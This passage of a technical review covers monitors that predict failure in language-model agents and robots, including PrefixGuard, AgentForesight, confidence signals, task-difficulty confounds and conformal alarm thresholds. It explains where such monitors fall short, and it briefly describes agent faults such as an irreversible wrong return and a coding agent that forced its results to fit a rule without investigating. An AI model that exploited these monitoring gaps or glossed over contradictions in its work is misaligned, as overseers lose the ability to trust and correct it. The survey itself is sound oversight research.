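Suppose the margin stays at +1 until an inevitable failure drops it to −1 for good. The value n steps before the failure is then 1 − 2γⁿ, which is negative only within the last 13 steps at γ = 0.95 and the last 68 at γ = 0.99. Before that, the value is positive even though failure is certain, so a filter that intervenes at zero does not act. Real margins usually shrink before a failure, which makes the error smaller, but some failures, such as a bag of sweets spilling, can happen without visible warning.

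*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted equation that preserves the exact theory's boundary between safe and doomed states. Its numerical results closely match conventional reachability solutions, which are practical only for systems with few dimensions.

In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) drop the explicit discount. They train the network on the worst safety reading over a random number of steps, n, along a recorded run. They include the network's current estimate at the end of that stretch only with probability δⁿ, which keeps training stable as long as δ is below 1. A separate setting, λ, controls how far ahead they look. At their chosen value of λ = 0.99, n would average 100 steps without the cap they impose because recorded runs are finite. In the older equation, moving γ towards 1 improved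 the approximation to the true value but made training less stable. Having two settings makes it possible to improve the approximation without losing stability, or the reverse.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid robot that had to keep its balance on flat and rough ground and avoid moving obstacles. Both the boundary of the safe region and the margins were more accurate than with one-step training. The values describe the robot's existing walking policy, so a "non-recoverable" state is one from which the robot will fall or collide under that policy, though another controller might still save it. The researchers also score how early the warning comes by dividing the time from the first predicted failure to the actual failure by the time from the start of the run to the failure, so a perfect score requires a warning at the first step. That is fair in their tests, where a random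 disturbance pushes the robot towards danger at the start of each run, but the score doesn't measure whether the warning came while a different response could still have prevented the failure.

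## Predictors trained on the records of finished runs

A value function needs a usable description of the state at every step, which is rarely available for software agents. The state of a coding agent, for example, includes every file on the machine and everything the agent has written so far. But developers do have logs of finished runs. Benchmarks for language-model agents have produced tens of thousands of them, each labeled as a success or failure, and the most direct way to estimate risk is to train a predictor on these logs.

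The training program cuts each finished run after every step, so a run of T steps yields T prefixes. Each prefix gets a label p, which is 1 for "at risk" and 0 otherwise. A sequence model then learns to turn a prefix into a risk estimate r between 0 and 1. The usual loss for one prefix is the binary cross-entropy,

−[ p · log r + (1 − p) · log(1 − r) ]

which is near zero when r is close to p and grows without limit as r approaches the wrong answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, average this loss over the prefixes of each run and then over runs, so a run of 80 steps counts no more than a run of eight.

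With enough data, the r that minimises the loss is the fraction of similar prefixes labelled 1. The score's meaning therefore depends on how researchers choose the labels, and they have tried three methods.

### Eventual failure, failure within H steps, and the decisive error

The simplest method labels every prefix of a run 1 if the run eventually failed and 0 if it succeeded. The opening steps of a failed run are therefore labeled 1, even though nothing may have gone wrong yet. Because successful runs open in much the same way, the predictor's score for an ordinary opening settles near the overall failure rate. An ideal predictor trained on these labels would output one minus the recoverability, averaged over the policies that produced the records.

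The horizon label asks whether the run fails within the next H steps:

p = 1 if the run failed and T − t ≤ H, and 0 otherwise

A failed run then has at most H + 1 positive prefixes. Every earlier prefix gets a 0, even if the log already contains clear evidence of trouble. In one customer-service run in Huang and colleagues' data, a simulated customer's phone could not send picture messages. The agent called a tool that was not available, repeated its repairs, never moved the phone off the slow 2G network, and handed the case over unresolved at step 20. With H = 3, only the prefixes from step 17 onwards are positive. The monitor trained on that label raised its alarm at step 13, which counts as a false alarm under the label even though an overseer would have wanted the warning.

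A label that counts back from the end of a run does not identify when recovery became impossible, because a run can end long after it is lost or while it can still succeed. The phone agent could probably have changed the network setting at step 19 and still succeeded. In a retail run from the same benchmark, a customer preferred to exchange a pair of boots rather than return them, but the agent filed a return first, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. That run could not succeed after the return, however long the conversation continued. The horizon label marks the last H + 1 prefixes of both runs as positive, without distinguishing whether recovery was still possible.

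Changing H doesn't help, because the time between when a run is lost and when it ends varies from run to run. In the seven-state corridor, F always comes two steps after D2, so H = 2 would label exactly the dead ends. The label would fail badly on the simulated robots of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, whose failed runs continued to the time limit, usually long after any fair chance of success had gone.

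In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to label the moment of the error itself. They studied teams of language-model agents that pass work to one another, where one agent's wrong result can mislead all the others. They define the decisive error as the step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their formula picks the earliest step at which some correct action, followed by some continuation, leads to success. Taken literally, the formula would pick the first step of almost any solvable task. The accompanying explanation adds the missing condition that no continuation by the same agents recovers from the error. With that condition, the decisive error is the point of no return under a fixed policy.

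The labels in their data set meet a weaker standard than this definition. For part of the data, they took successful runs, inserted a faulty step at a random place, let the agents continue and kept only the runs that then failed. One failed continuation is weak evidence that every continuation would fail, since a state with a recoverability of 0.5 would lead to failure half the time. For runs that had failed naturally, language models proposed candidate steps, and further model calls voted on whether each candidate was a real, substantive and decisive error and the earliest one. No runs were restarted from these steps, so the labels reflect only the models' judgments about recoverability.

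The way Zhang and colleagues use the labels is more convincing. They take two prefixes from each failed run. One stops just before the decisive error, and the correct verdict on it is "continue". The other includes the error, and the correct verdict is an alarm that names the step and the agent responsible. For a prefix x with correct verdict v\* and a wrong verdict v, the loss is

−log σ( β · [ log( π(v\*|x) / π₀(v\*|x) ) − log( π(v|x) / π₀(v|x) ) ] )

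Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a verdict, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the correct verdict gains probability relative to the wrong one. The two prefixes differ by a single turn, so the model can't tell them apart by recognising the task or the agents and has to respond to what happened in that turn. A second stage of training rewards the model for naming the right step, with partial credit for near misses.

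The resulting model is small, with seven billion parameters. On held-out runs, it identified the exact decisive step in 59.5% of failures and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of successes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, identified the step in 54.0% of failures and raised a false alarm in 43.2% of successes. However, Zhang and colleagues had filtered out any successful run with an invalid tool call or a turn that a language model judged to be off its sub-goal. These filters remove many of the runs in which agents make mistakes and recover, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

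The alarm is also meant to sound at the error rather than before it. That is soon enough when the damage comes from later agents building on a wrong result, but it would have been too late for the mistaken share order, where the error itself was irreversible. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses a similar label for agents that browse websites. It finds the first critical error that the agent never corrected, then labels prefixes of the run that end before that error as sound and the rest as already on a path to failure.

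### PrefixGuard, from log to alarm

Huang and colleagues built their monitor, PrefixGuard, from 62,227 recorded runs by 39 language models on four benchmarks: WebArena (tasks on websites), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (varied tasks that test reusable agent skills) and TerminalBench (tasks at a command line). They trained on about 70% of the runs and divided the rest among setting thresholds, choosing the best version of each trained model and testing.

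Agent logs mix messages, tool calls and error text in formats that differ between benchmarks. A parser therefore turns each step into a record with seven fields: metadata, observation, action, tool, arguments, result and status. A language model proposes the parser's rules once per benchmark, from twelve sample steps. After that, the method uses no language model, so scoring a step takes little compute.

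The program then converts the text of the record into 4,096 numbers that measure how often particular words and word pairs occur, giving less weight to those that are common everywhere. A small network maps these numbers to probabilities over 16 event types, or 32 for TerminalBench. The network learns these types during training, without a predefined list, because it predicts better when it groups steps with similar consequences for the run. Calls to quite different tools can therefore end up in the same group.

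The event probabilities go into a gated recurrent unit, a network that keeps a running summary of its inputs and updates it at each step. The summary is 16 or 32 numbers long, and an update takes the same amount of computation at step 5 as at step 500. A last layer turns the summary into the risk estimate. Because the summary reflects earlier events, a failed tool call can raise the estimate slightly at the start of a run and much more after several failed repairs. The event network and the recurrent network train together on the cross-entropy loss.

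Huang and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs that they kept out of training. They take the highest score each run reaches and place the threshold just above about 90% of these maxima. On WebArena, with 136 such runs, it lies just above the 124th-lowest maximum. If future successful runs resemble these, on average no more than 10% of them should trigger an alarm. This false-alarm rate is per run because the threshold is based on each run's maximum, whereas the rates for the sepsis flags are per moment.

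### Lead against coverage

The researchers trained a separate model for each of the 24 combinations of benchmark and warning horizon. They compared the models by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when a score ranks positive prefixes above negative ones. An uninformative score has an AUPRC equal to the share of positive prefixes. PrefixGuard had a higher AUPRC than every baseline in all 24 settings. Averaged over horizons, its margin over the strongest baseline ranged from 12.0 percentage points on TerminalBench to 21.9 on WebArena.

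That baseline was a recurrent network that received only the tool's name and status at each step. PrefixGuard's advantage over it comes from using the full text of each step rather than from the learned events. A version without the events, working directly from the word counts, scored 0.4 to 2.4 points higher than the version with them. Although the events lower the score slightly, they let Huang and colleagues build a diagram of at most a few dozen states, on which a person can trace how a run reached its alarm. The account of the boots comes from this kind of analysis.

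The table shows results at the alarm threshold. Lead is the share of the run remaining when the alarm sounds, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

| Benchmark | H | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 | 51.4% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| | 9 | 54.7% | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| | unlimited | 65.7% | 9.1% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
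| | 15 | 85.8% | 10.9% | 38.4% |
| | unlimited | 87.8% | 10.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | 3 | 74.1% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| | 32 | 55.1% | 9.7% | 33.1% |
| | unlimited | 69.6% | 10.1% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | 3 | 96.4% | 9.5% | 22.4% |
| | 37 | 80.8% | 11.1% | 47.7% |
| | unlimited | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.3% |

Averaged over all horizons, the detection rate ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. False alarm rates only roughly met the 10% budget, and every τ²-Bench model exceeded it. The average lead was 15 to 39% of the run, compared with 3 to 12% for the baselines. One baseline, a standard anomaly detector, caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but its lead was only 4 to 8%, which is one or two steps in a run of average length.

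A longer prediction horizon, H, increases lead time but usually lowers the detection rate. Huang and colleagues explain that a larger H labels more prefixes as positive while they are still far from the failure. Those labels are noisier, which makes a good threshold harder to find. On SkillsBench, raising H from 3 to 32 increased the lead from 6% to 33% of the run but cut the detection rate from 74% to 55%. WebArena was the exception, where the detection rate rose slightly along with the lead.

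The models with an unlimited horizon, which use the eventual-failure label, look best. They warn much earlier than the others, and on every benchmark they catch more failures than the model with the longest finite horizon. Dividing their lead by their detection rate gives the lead for the failures they catch, which is about 80% of the run on SkillsBench. Apparently, something in the first fifth of those runs already predicts failure, before many agents have had time to go wrong.

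The predictor may be relying on which task the agent is attempting. Every task in the test set also occurs in the training set, and TerminalBench has 89 tasks with about 270 training runs each. A model could therefore learn which tasks usually end in failure and predict failure as soon as it recognises one. A network that averages the word counts of all the steps so far, ignoring their order, did about as well as the recurrent one or better at horizons of 16 steps and above, which also suggests this explanation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks.

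### Which signals are informative early

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's own uncertainty gives early signs of failure on research tasks, where the agent searches the web and opens pages until it can answer a hard question. The researchers used five open-weight models of 27 billion to one trillion parameters. The three question sets were BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, both about facts that are hard to find online, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is at expert level. The agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100 with every tool call. The researchers also computed four measures from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, such as their entropy.

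At the end of a run, the last stated confidence separated failures from successes well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. Averaging confidence over recent steps or combining several signals in a classifier hardly helped. The best of these attempts used the lowest confidence so far and reached 0.62 at the halfway point.

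In the main experiments, Li and colleagues asked the agent how likely its next action was to turn up relevant information. They also asked one model how likely its final answer was to be right, and saw the same pattern on the two benchmarks they tried. This suggests that the early signal wasn't weak just because the main experiments asked about the next action.

They attribute this to path switching. Research agents often drop one line of search for another, so a confidence score taken halfway through a run may refer to a line that has no bearing on the final answer. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of the clues. On the next step it found the right man, and its confidence rose to 95%. An overseer who stopped the run when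 confidence was lowest would have prevented the agent from finding him.

A search for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found at least one switch of approach in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last switch and 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. This evidence fits the explanation, but the increase could also come from timing, because steps after the last switch are closer to the end of the run, where confidence becomes informative anyway.

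The results are better for coding. On TerminalBench, confidence half-way through a run had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Li and colleagues suggest this is because a coding agent changes files as it works, which makes a bad approach harder to abandon. Agents did switch approaches less often on these tasks.

Behaviour may also be a better early signal than confidence. In a small experiment, a second model monitored one agent's BrowseComp runs for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was the better signal, at 0.93 against 0.81. The experiment covered one agent model and one benchmark, and repeated failed searches could mean that the question was hard.

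Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, report much earlier warnings on the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench. Their score combines four signals at each step: how improbable the model found its own content words (U), how closely the agent repeats itself (D₁), how far a tool's result differs in meaning from the call (D₂), and how far the customer's reply differs from the agent's message (D₃). The risk of a step is the largest of the four after weighting,

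r = max( U, α · D₁, β · D₂, γ · D₃ )

and the score for the run combines the worst step with the average of the worst few. The maximum keeps one serious breakdown from disappearing among many normal steps. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score crossed its threshold within the first 20% of the run in 68.0% of failed airline tasks, 97.3% of failed retail tasks and 97.4% of failed telecom tasks.

These detection rates mean little without a false-alarm rate, and Tayebati and colleagues do not report how many successful runs crossed the same threshold. Their full-run score for Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail tasks had an AUROC of 0.673. If the early score ranks runs no better than that, an alarm that catches 97.3% of failures must also go off in at least 31% of successful runs. If the scores of failed and successful runs also follow bell curves of equal width, the false-alarm rate is about 90%.

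At the other extreme, the signal studied in *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) comes late. The paper looks for places where a coding agent writes down a conflict and then carries on without resolving it. In one task, an agent had to work out which variables in a data set influence which others, knowing that nothing influences the variable U. Its algorithm returned two links pointing into U. The agent noted the contradiction and reversed the links to satisfy the rule, without investigating why the algorithm had returned them.

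Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, flagged this pattern in 16 of 44 runs on TerminalBench tasks, and 15 of the 16 failed. Of the 28 unflagged runs, 13 failed. The judge therefore flagged 54% of the failed runs and 6% of the successful ones. In failed runs, the first flag came at a median of 84% of the way through, with nine steps left. This lead is uncertain because the judge read each run after it had finished and might not have flagged the same step live. A count of words such as "but" and "however" separated failures from successes about as well as the judge did. With a second agent model, 75% of flagged runs and 55% of unflagged ones failed, a difference that could be due to chance.

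These studies disagree partly because their tasks differ. A research agent can keep its options open until late in a run, while a customer-service conversation starts with a specific request and is often over in about 15 steps. Giving times as fractions of a run also hides the number of steps involved. The nine steps left after a late flag in a coding run are about as many as an entire WebArena run contains. The signals also become available at different times. An agent can state its confidence at the first step, but it cannot write down a conflict before running into one, and some agents write down no reasoning for a judge to examine. The largest difficulty is that none of these overall scores shows whether a predictor recognises failing runs or just hard tasks.

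### Comparing runs of the same task

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task a risk of 0.9. Its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, because every attempt has the same score. Such a predictor could help an overseer decide which task to give the agent, but not which attempt at that task to stop.

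AUROC compares pairs, each made up of one failed and one successful run. If w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same model on the same task, then

AUROC(pooled) = w · AUROC(same task) + (1 − w) · AUROC(different tasks or models)

In the main collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was at most 0.07%, so the usual figure almost entirely reflects comparisons between different tasks or models. They separated the two parts using records in which the same model had attempted the same task several times. The table gives results for 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models. The "past failure rate" predictor uses only how often the model's other attempts at the task failed, and nothing from the current run.

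| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Past failure rate | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Run so far, 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Run so far, 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Run so far, 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Run so far, 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

By the usual measure, the predictor that ignores the run is far better. On another 67,074 runs by a stronger model, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth. EarlyEval, a monitor released by other researchers, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on those runs before the agent had acted, when its score could depend only on the task. Its within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and still below 0.58 at the end of the run. Predictors that use the agent's hidden activations averaged about 0.51 on two other models.

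Run length can be a misleading warning sign because it is confounded with task difficulty. Failed runs tend to be longer overall, but *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that Mehtiyev and Assunção found the reverse across 9,374 runs when task difficulty was held constant. In the data of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, a predictor based on length alone beat the hidden-activation predictors on the pooled measure but did no better than chance within tasks.

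A test's design can also leak a run's final length to the predictor. Many studies, including those of Li and colleagues and Tayebati and colleagues, measure progress as a percentage of the finished run, but nobody watching a live run knows when it has reached 25%. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor and measured an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark and 0.57 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of the run available. Predicting from final length alone gave 0.61.

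This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that the early alarms in the other studies come from recognising hard tasks, though it doesn't prove it. On τ²-Bench, a task's past failure rate gave a median AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of service area, model and agent set-up. The TRACER scores, computed from complete conversations with other models, ranged from 0.673 to 0.809. Huang and colleagues had hundreds of runs of some tasks and could have compared runs of the same task, but they report only pooled results. Pandya and colleagues list task difficulty among the explanations they cannot rule out.

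Li and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty by sorting one model's BrowseComp questions into three bands according to how many of eight attempts succeeded. Within the bands, confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.57 just before the last switch of path and 0.74 to 0.82 five steps after it. The late signal therefore reflects more than difficulty, although questions within a band still vary in how hard they are.

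Among the monitors that report good results, AgentForesight comes closest to a within-task test. Its inserted errors create failed versions of runs that originally succeeded, so a monitor cannot use task difficulty to tell the two versions apart. It might still tell them apart by the artificial error, if errors inserted by a program are easier to spot than those an agent makes unprompted. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for inserted and natural errors separately.

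Where a within-task signal exists, it grows as the run goes on and is stronger for weaker agents. Among 17 models on a set of assistant tasks, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Weak agents often fail in conspicuous ways, such as looping or misusing a tool, whereas a strong agent's failed run may look the same as its successful ones until late. Monitors of this kind may therefore work less well as agents improve. The models also differed in other ways, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat the link with capability as a correlation.

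They also estimated how accurate a monitor would have to be to save compute. Replaying recorded runs under a fixed budget, they tested whether stopping unpromising runs after five turns improved on only choosing tasks by their chance of success. Stopping early helped only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with the larger of two budgets and 0.93 with the smaller. The actual early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. The tradeoff is different for an overseer who wants to prevent an irreversible action, because a needless pause may waste a minute while a missed failure may do much more harm. A weaker signal could then be worth acting on, but a monitor that scores at chance within tasks would still give no reason to pause one attempt rather than another.

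## Turning a risk score into an alarm

To use a risk estimate, an overseer needs a rule that decides at every step whether to raise the alarm. The simplest rule raises it the first time the score reaches a fixed threshold. Choosing that threshold is hard because the monitor checks the score many times in each run, and most runs may well succeed.

### Thresholds, persistence and levels of alarm

The rule for sounding an alarm strongly affects the number of alarms from hospital monitors. These monitors usually sound an alarm when a measurement has been past a limit for some seconds. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* uses 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients to predict how often a low-oxygen alarm would sound at different settings. With a limit of 85% oxygen saturation and a delay of 20 seconds, it would sound 4.8 times per patient per day. Increasing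 the delay to 40 seconds would reduce this to 2.7, while keeping the 20-second delay and lowering the limit to 83% would reduce it to 1.9. Longer delays reduce alarms because many measurements soon return within the limit. For fast breathing, 71% of alarms would last 30 seconds or less.

Reducing the number of alarms may remove true alarms as well as false ones. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that ten more seconds of delay could remove up to 42% of low-oxygen alarms and 55% of slow-heartbeat alarms. But the records don't show which of those patients would have returned to normal and which would have got worse.

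For an agent, the equivalent rule requires the score to stay above the threshold for m steps in a row. This ignores isolated spikes, so the designer can lower the threshold without adding false alarms, but the alarm can't sound until m − 1 steps after the streak begins. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested this tradeoff on language models, using monitors that score every token (a word or part of a word) of a response. It required 1, 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row and reset the threshold each time to keep the false-alarm budget at 5%. Longer streaks allowed lower thresholds, so the monitors flagged more tokens before the failure. But the first alarm came no earlier, because many of the extra flags came before the streak was long enough to trigger it.

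A rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, doesn't need an unbroken streak. It keeps a running total C of how far the score r exceeds a reference level k, and never lets the total fall below zero:

C(t) = max( 0, C(t − 1) + r(t) − k )

The alarm sounds when C reaches a limit h. With k = 0.3 and h = 1, three steps at 0.65 trigger it, as do ten steps at 0.4. A single spike to 0.9 adds only 0.6, and C falls again if the next scores are below 0.3. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies this rule to measures of how surprising an agent's behaviour is.

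Scores can also drift over the phases of a normal run. *ReAP* (2026), a monitor for robots, therefore tries thresholds that vary with the time step, the fraction of the run completed, or the stage of the run. The last two depend on the run's total length, which is available to a live monitor only if it was fixed in advance. ReAP uses one score to recognise failures and another to predict them, and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. Because each score is calibrated separately, two thresholds set for 5% false alarms could together produce up to 10%.

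Some systems have separate alarm levels for notice and for action. Slides from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describe how airliners do this to avoid collisions. The crew hear "Traffic, traffic" when another aircraft is 20 to 48 seconds from its closest approach, depending on the sensitivity setting. They look for the other aircraft and prepare, but must not manoeuvre. The alarm that calls for a manoeuvre comes at 15 to 35 seconds.

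A single score can serve both purposes if it has two thresholds. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), the score measures how much a coding agent cycles through the same states. A threshold of 0.957 caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms, which would suit an automatic reset. A threshold of 0.750 caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were true, which would suit an alert to a person. However, the paper also reports an F1 score of 0.904 and a lift of 1.02 for the full monitor on these runs. If lift has its usual meaning here, the share of alarms that are true divided by the share of all runs that fail, then more than four in five of the runs failed, and an alarm on every run would have been right almost as often as the alarms at 0.750.

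### When failures are rare

Most agents worth deploying fail much less often than that. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs fail, and a monitor detects 90% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 90 of the 100 failures and also flags 495 of the 9,900 successes. Only 15% of its alarms are true. In general, if a share π of runs fail, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are true = πd / ( πd + (1 − π)f )

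The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half the alarms in this example to be true. Catching the ten missed failures would barely increase the share of alarms that are true.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang et al., 2026) uses this formula to tell an operator how likely an alarm from its robot monitor is to be true. The method chooses a threshold that keeps d above one limit and f below another with high confidence, then puts the two limits into the formula. In the paper's tests, this gave a lower bound of 58 to 71% on the share of alarms that are true. The bound depends on π, so it would be much lower for a robot that seldom fails.

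### How false alarms add up over a run

If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a successful run of 200 steps is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. Real scores are correlated from step to step, so given only the per-step rate, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the same runs cross the threshold at every step, to 20%, if no run crosses it twice.

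*Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect in monitors that detect changes in a language model or in the model that grades it. A standard statistical test with a 5% error rate, repeated at every observation without correction, raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one data set and 67% in another. In streams that did change, 16 of 60 alarms in the first data set and 10 of 60 in the second came before the change.

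An alarm based on a risk score can flag too many successful runs even after the scores are calibrated as probabilities. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that flags a run when a second model's estimate of its chance of success falls below α. On a set of research questions with α = 0.4, the rule flagged 60% of the successful runs. The paper also recalibrated the scores so that, for example, about 30% of steps scored 0.3 should belong to successful runs. The false-alarm rate still exceeded α in some tests, because the alarm depends on the lowest score in the whole run and calibration only makes the scores accurate at individual steps.

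A run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest risk score reaches the threshold, so the designer needs to know only how that highest score is distributed among successful runs.

### Calibrating on successful runs

PrefixGuard's threshold, set just above about 90% of the maxima from successful runs, is an example of split-conformal calibration. In general, with n successful runs that played no part in training and a false-alarm budget α, the threshold goes just above the maximum that, counting from the lowest, is in position

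k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The guarantee assumes that the next successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 runs is equally likely. That run's maximum score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it ranks above position k with probability at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is no more than α. The bound holds for any score, however poor. With the 136 runs and position 124 that Huang and colleagues used on WebArena, it is 13/137, or 9.5%.

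If k is larger than n, no threshold can meet the budget. A 10% budget needs at least nine successful runs, a 5% budget needs 19, and a 1% budget needs 99. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) had only five calibration runs on a real robot, so its alarm there had a budget of 50%.

The 10% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as future runs. As *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* points out, it may not hold for the one set a team has. With 136 calibration runs, the true false-alarm rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, and exceeds 10% for roughly four sets in ten. PrefixGuard's τ²-Bench models all shared the same calibration runs, which may help explain why they all exceeded the false-alarm budget.

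Sadhuka and colleagues use a stricter method. They choose the threshold so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of calibration runs, the false-alarm rate is at most α. This requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs, so a 10% rate with 95% confidence takes 29 runs instead of nine. The threshold is also higher, so the monitor misses more failures. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of guarantee on mathematical solutions and found that the one that holds only on average caught more errors.

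Sadhuka and colleagues recover some of the lost detections by changing the score. At each step, they estimate how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and set the threshold on that ratio. On the research questions at α = 0.4, this caught 78% of failures with 31% false alarms. The same strict calibration applied to the raw score caught 36% of failures with 12% false alarms. The ratio also led to earlier alarms on mathematical problems.

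Schirmer and colleagues found instead that a single threshold on the raw score flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps, well before the ratio method did. Part of the disagreement may arise because they average delay only over the failures a monitor catches. A monitor that also catches some difficult failures late therefore looks slower than one that misses them.

All these guarantees depend on future runs resembling the calibration runs. A new task or a new version of the agent can break that assumption. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a robot monitor on familiar tasks and acknowledges that exchangeability holds only approximately on new ones, though successful runs had similar scores on both. Podolinsky and colleagues found that a standard threshold on the maximum score was less reliable on new tasks. Over 14 repetitions of their experiment, the threshold met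 its false-alarm target in 57 to 71% of repetitions on familiar tasks, depending on the target, and in at most 21% on new ones.

Their own method, which also uses failed runs for calibration, met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86% of cases on new tasks. The comparison favours it somewhat, because it set no threshold in four to seven of the 14 repetitions, and those don't count against it. In principle, its advantage is that it also puts a lower limit on the detection rate. Calibrating on successes alone sets no such limit, since a monitor that never sounds an alarm has no false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues count a detection only if the alarm comes by the time the mistake becomes apparent, which may be after the point of no return.

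A team can keep updating the alarm threshold after deployment, but including failed runs can make the alarm miss most failures. In one simulated test in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, updating only after successful runs gave a false-alarm rate of 8.2% and flagged 94.1% of failures by the end of the run. Updating after every run reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.5% but flagged only 29.4% of failures, because high scores from failed runs had raised the threshold too far.

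### A cascade that aborts doomed runs

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined several of these ideas in a system that stops language-model agents early to save compute. They tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in two text environments. In TextCraft the agent crafts an item by following recipes, and in WebShop it finds and buys a product that matches a request. They used 800 runs for each combination of model and environment.

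The risk estimate comes from the agent's hidden activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it produces text. After each of the first six rounds (a round is one action and the environment's reply), the system takes the activations of one layer at the last token of the agent's action. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the run will fail. Each round has its own probe, trained on the runs still going at that point. No probe scored a task it had been trained on.

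For comparison, Ruan and colleagues built a score from the agent's behaviour alone, using features such as the probability it gave to its own words and the number of error messages so far. This score was barely better than chance in the first round and became informative only around the third or fourth, when more than a third of runs had finished. They report that the probes did at least as well in the first round as the behavioural score did at its best, two to three rounds later. However, how early the probes became informative depended on the model and benchmark. For two models on TextCraft, the probes' first-round AUROC was 0.86 and 0.81. On WebShop, the smallest model's probe began at 0.59 and reached 0.90 only in round three, and the Llama model's was close to chance for two rounds. Adding the behavioural features to the probes didn't improve them, but those features were deliberately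 simple, so a richer monitor such as PrefixGuard might still help.

Each probe is followed by a gate, which aborts the run if the score is above a threshold. Each gate has a budget, the share of successful runs it must let through. To set the threshold, Ruan and colleagues count how many successful calibration runs would pass and calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound, the lowest true pass rate compatible with that count at 95% confidence. If 98 of 100 successful runs pass, the bound is 93.8%, which is too low for a budget of 95%; one more pass raises it to 95.3%, which is enough. If there are too few successful calibration runs to support a gate's budget, that gate never aborts a run.

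This caution matters with small samples. In a test of a single gate with a 95% budget, a threshold that met the budget only on average let through 93.3% and 94.0% of successful runs for two of the three models. The Clopper–Pearson gates let through 96.6 to 97.7% for all three, but saved less compute.

Several gates together can stop more successful runs than any one of them does alone. Two gates that each pass 98% of successful runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore choose the budgets jointly. Each of the six gates can have a budget of 85, 90, 95, 98, 99 or 100%, which gives 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. They simulate every combination on a second set of tasks and keep those in which the share of successful runs that pass all six gates is at least two percentage points above the overall target. From these they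 pick the one that saves the most.

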